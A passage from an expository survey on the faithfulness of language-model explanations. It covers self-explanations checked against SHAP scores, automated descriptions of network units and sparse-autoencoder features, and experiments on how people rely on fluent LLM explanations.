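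Researchers can compare the direction a language model gives for each feature's effect with SHAP scores calculated for that same model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) did this on financial data and found features that a model labelled positive although their SHAP scores showed a strongly negative effect. Asking for a rationale raised the average agreement for one small model, Gemma-2-9B, only from 50.0% to 57.2%. The paper suggests that models infer a feature's effect from its name. For example, a model might describe "savings" as helping an applicant because savings usually do, regardless of how they affect its own answers.

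Comparing two forms of explanation from the same model gives weaker evidence, because both can be false even when they agree, and a difference between them does not mean that either is unfaithful. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two records described the same thing, then asked them for feature scores and a counterfactual. With Claude 4.6, the features that changed in the counterfactual overlapped more with the high-scoring ones.

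*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' accounts of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions less accurate. A researcher who requests an answer and an explanation together may therefore be studying different behavior than if the model only answered. This is a serious problem for tests that change the prompt, but a smaller one if the researcher gets the original answer before asking for an explanation and gets the answers to the changed prompts in the same way. Even then, success shows only that the account predicts behavior, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 would predict its correct answers to other sums very well.

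### Descriptions of units inside a network

A language model contains many small units, each of which produces a number, called its activation, in response to text. Some are artificial neurons. Others come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a network's activity with a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can show what a unit responds to by listing the texts that activate it most, or by writing a sentence such as "This unit responds to texts about debt."

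The list is a set of examples, and it is true if the unit had those activations. The sentence is closer to a rule, because it also makes a claim about texts that nobody has tried.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard way to write and score a one-sentence description of a unit. A language model writes the description from texts that activate the unit. Another language model then uses only the description to predict the unit's activations on new texts. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

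Two scoring systems dominate, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI's 2023 method simulates the unit by predicting how strongly it will activate. The Delphi system, which the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2024, predicts only which texts activate the unit, a task called detection. This simpler task and the use of openly available models make Delphi about 150 times cheaper.

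For example, suppose a unit responds to any text about debt and its description is "texts about mortgages". The new texts are about a mortgage, a student loan, a credit card bill and the weather. A predictor using the description will predict a response only to the mortgage text. It will be right about the mortgage and weather texts but wrong about the other two, so the detection score is 2/4.

The problem may be the description itself. If the activating texts mentioned student loans, the language model that wrote the description missed them, and a better writer could produce "texts about debt" from the same evidence.

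But the activating texts might all have been about mortgages, because mortgages activate this unit most strongly. In that case "texts about mortgages" is a sensible summary of misleading examples, and a better writer would probably make the same mistake. The remedy is to include texts that activate the unit more weakly.

Some units can't be captured by any short description. A unit might respond only to mortgages and rugby results. A sentence about either subject would miss the other, and a sentence broad enough to include both would probably cover many texts that don't activate the unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore writes five descriptions for each unit and compares their meanings. Similar descriptions suggest that the unit has a single meaning, while very different ones suggest several. The method reports both the best and the average score, since one description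 may fit well even when the others don't.

A description can also be too broad, and new test sentences can reveal this. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model uses each description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. If a unit responds only to mortgages but is described as "texts about debt", sentences about student loans will not activate it. Ten sentences are enough to expose a badly wrong description but may miss a rare exception.

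Even a description that predicts a unit's activations perfectly covers only what makes the unit respond, not how the unit affects what the model writes next. *FADE* (2025) examines a unit that promotes words related to trouble. A description based on the texts that activate the unit, which emphasized the phrase "into trouble", scored higher on clarity. Descriptions from simpler methods, including one based on the words the unit makes more likely, scored higher on faithfulness, which here concerns the unit's effect on the output. The two scores measure different things, so neither can replace the other. *FADE* also notes that reading the activating texts sometimes fails to reveal the concept. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that scores from simulated activations miss many kinds of bad description.

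### Credit for fluency

Critics of free text worry that readers give it credit for sounding like an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent, persuasive text can lead people to accept wrong answers.

The best direct evidence comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). Each of 320 participants judged either which of 20 students would pass a class or which of 20 people earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by GPT-4o. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong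 predictions at least as much as on right ones.

However, more persuasive wording didn't increase reliance further, and extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less effect than neutral ones. People were therefore not simply responding to style. The experiment had no placebo text, so the extra reliance could have come from the reasons given or from the mere presence of an explanation.

Defenders of free text can reply that some content can be expressed only in that form. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the text beside the circuit board warned that the heat map showed the location of the suspected defect but not its type. Highlighting could not have conveyed that warning. An argument with several steps would be equally hard to present as a bar chart.

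Such content can help people a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They were right 48.5% of the time with only the AI's predictions and 72.5% of the time with explanations by a language model, while the AI itself was right 60% of the time. With expert explanations, participants were right only 55.5% of the time, so just having an explanation can't account for the whole gain. Readers of a logic question have everything they need to check the argument, but nobody can verify from a short profile that a student will fail.

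The defense is weaker for the lender's letter. A table of eight cases contains everything that the letter's scores, rule and counterfactual convey about the model's decisions. Only the claim that people with low debt are careful needs words, and it is also the only claim that cannot be checked by testing the model. Similarly, a reader who follows the argument in an LSAT explanation can find out whether the answer is right, but not whether the model used that argument to reach it.
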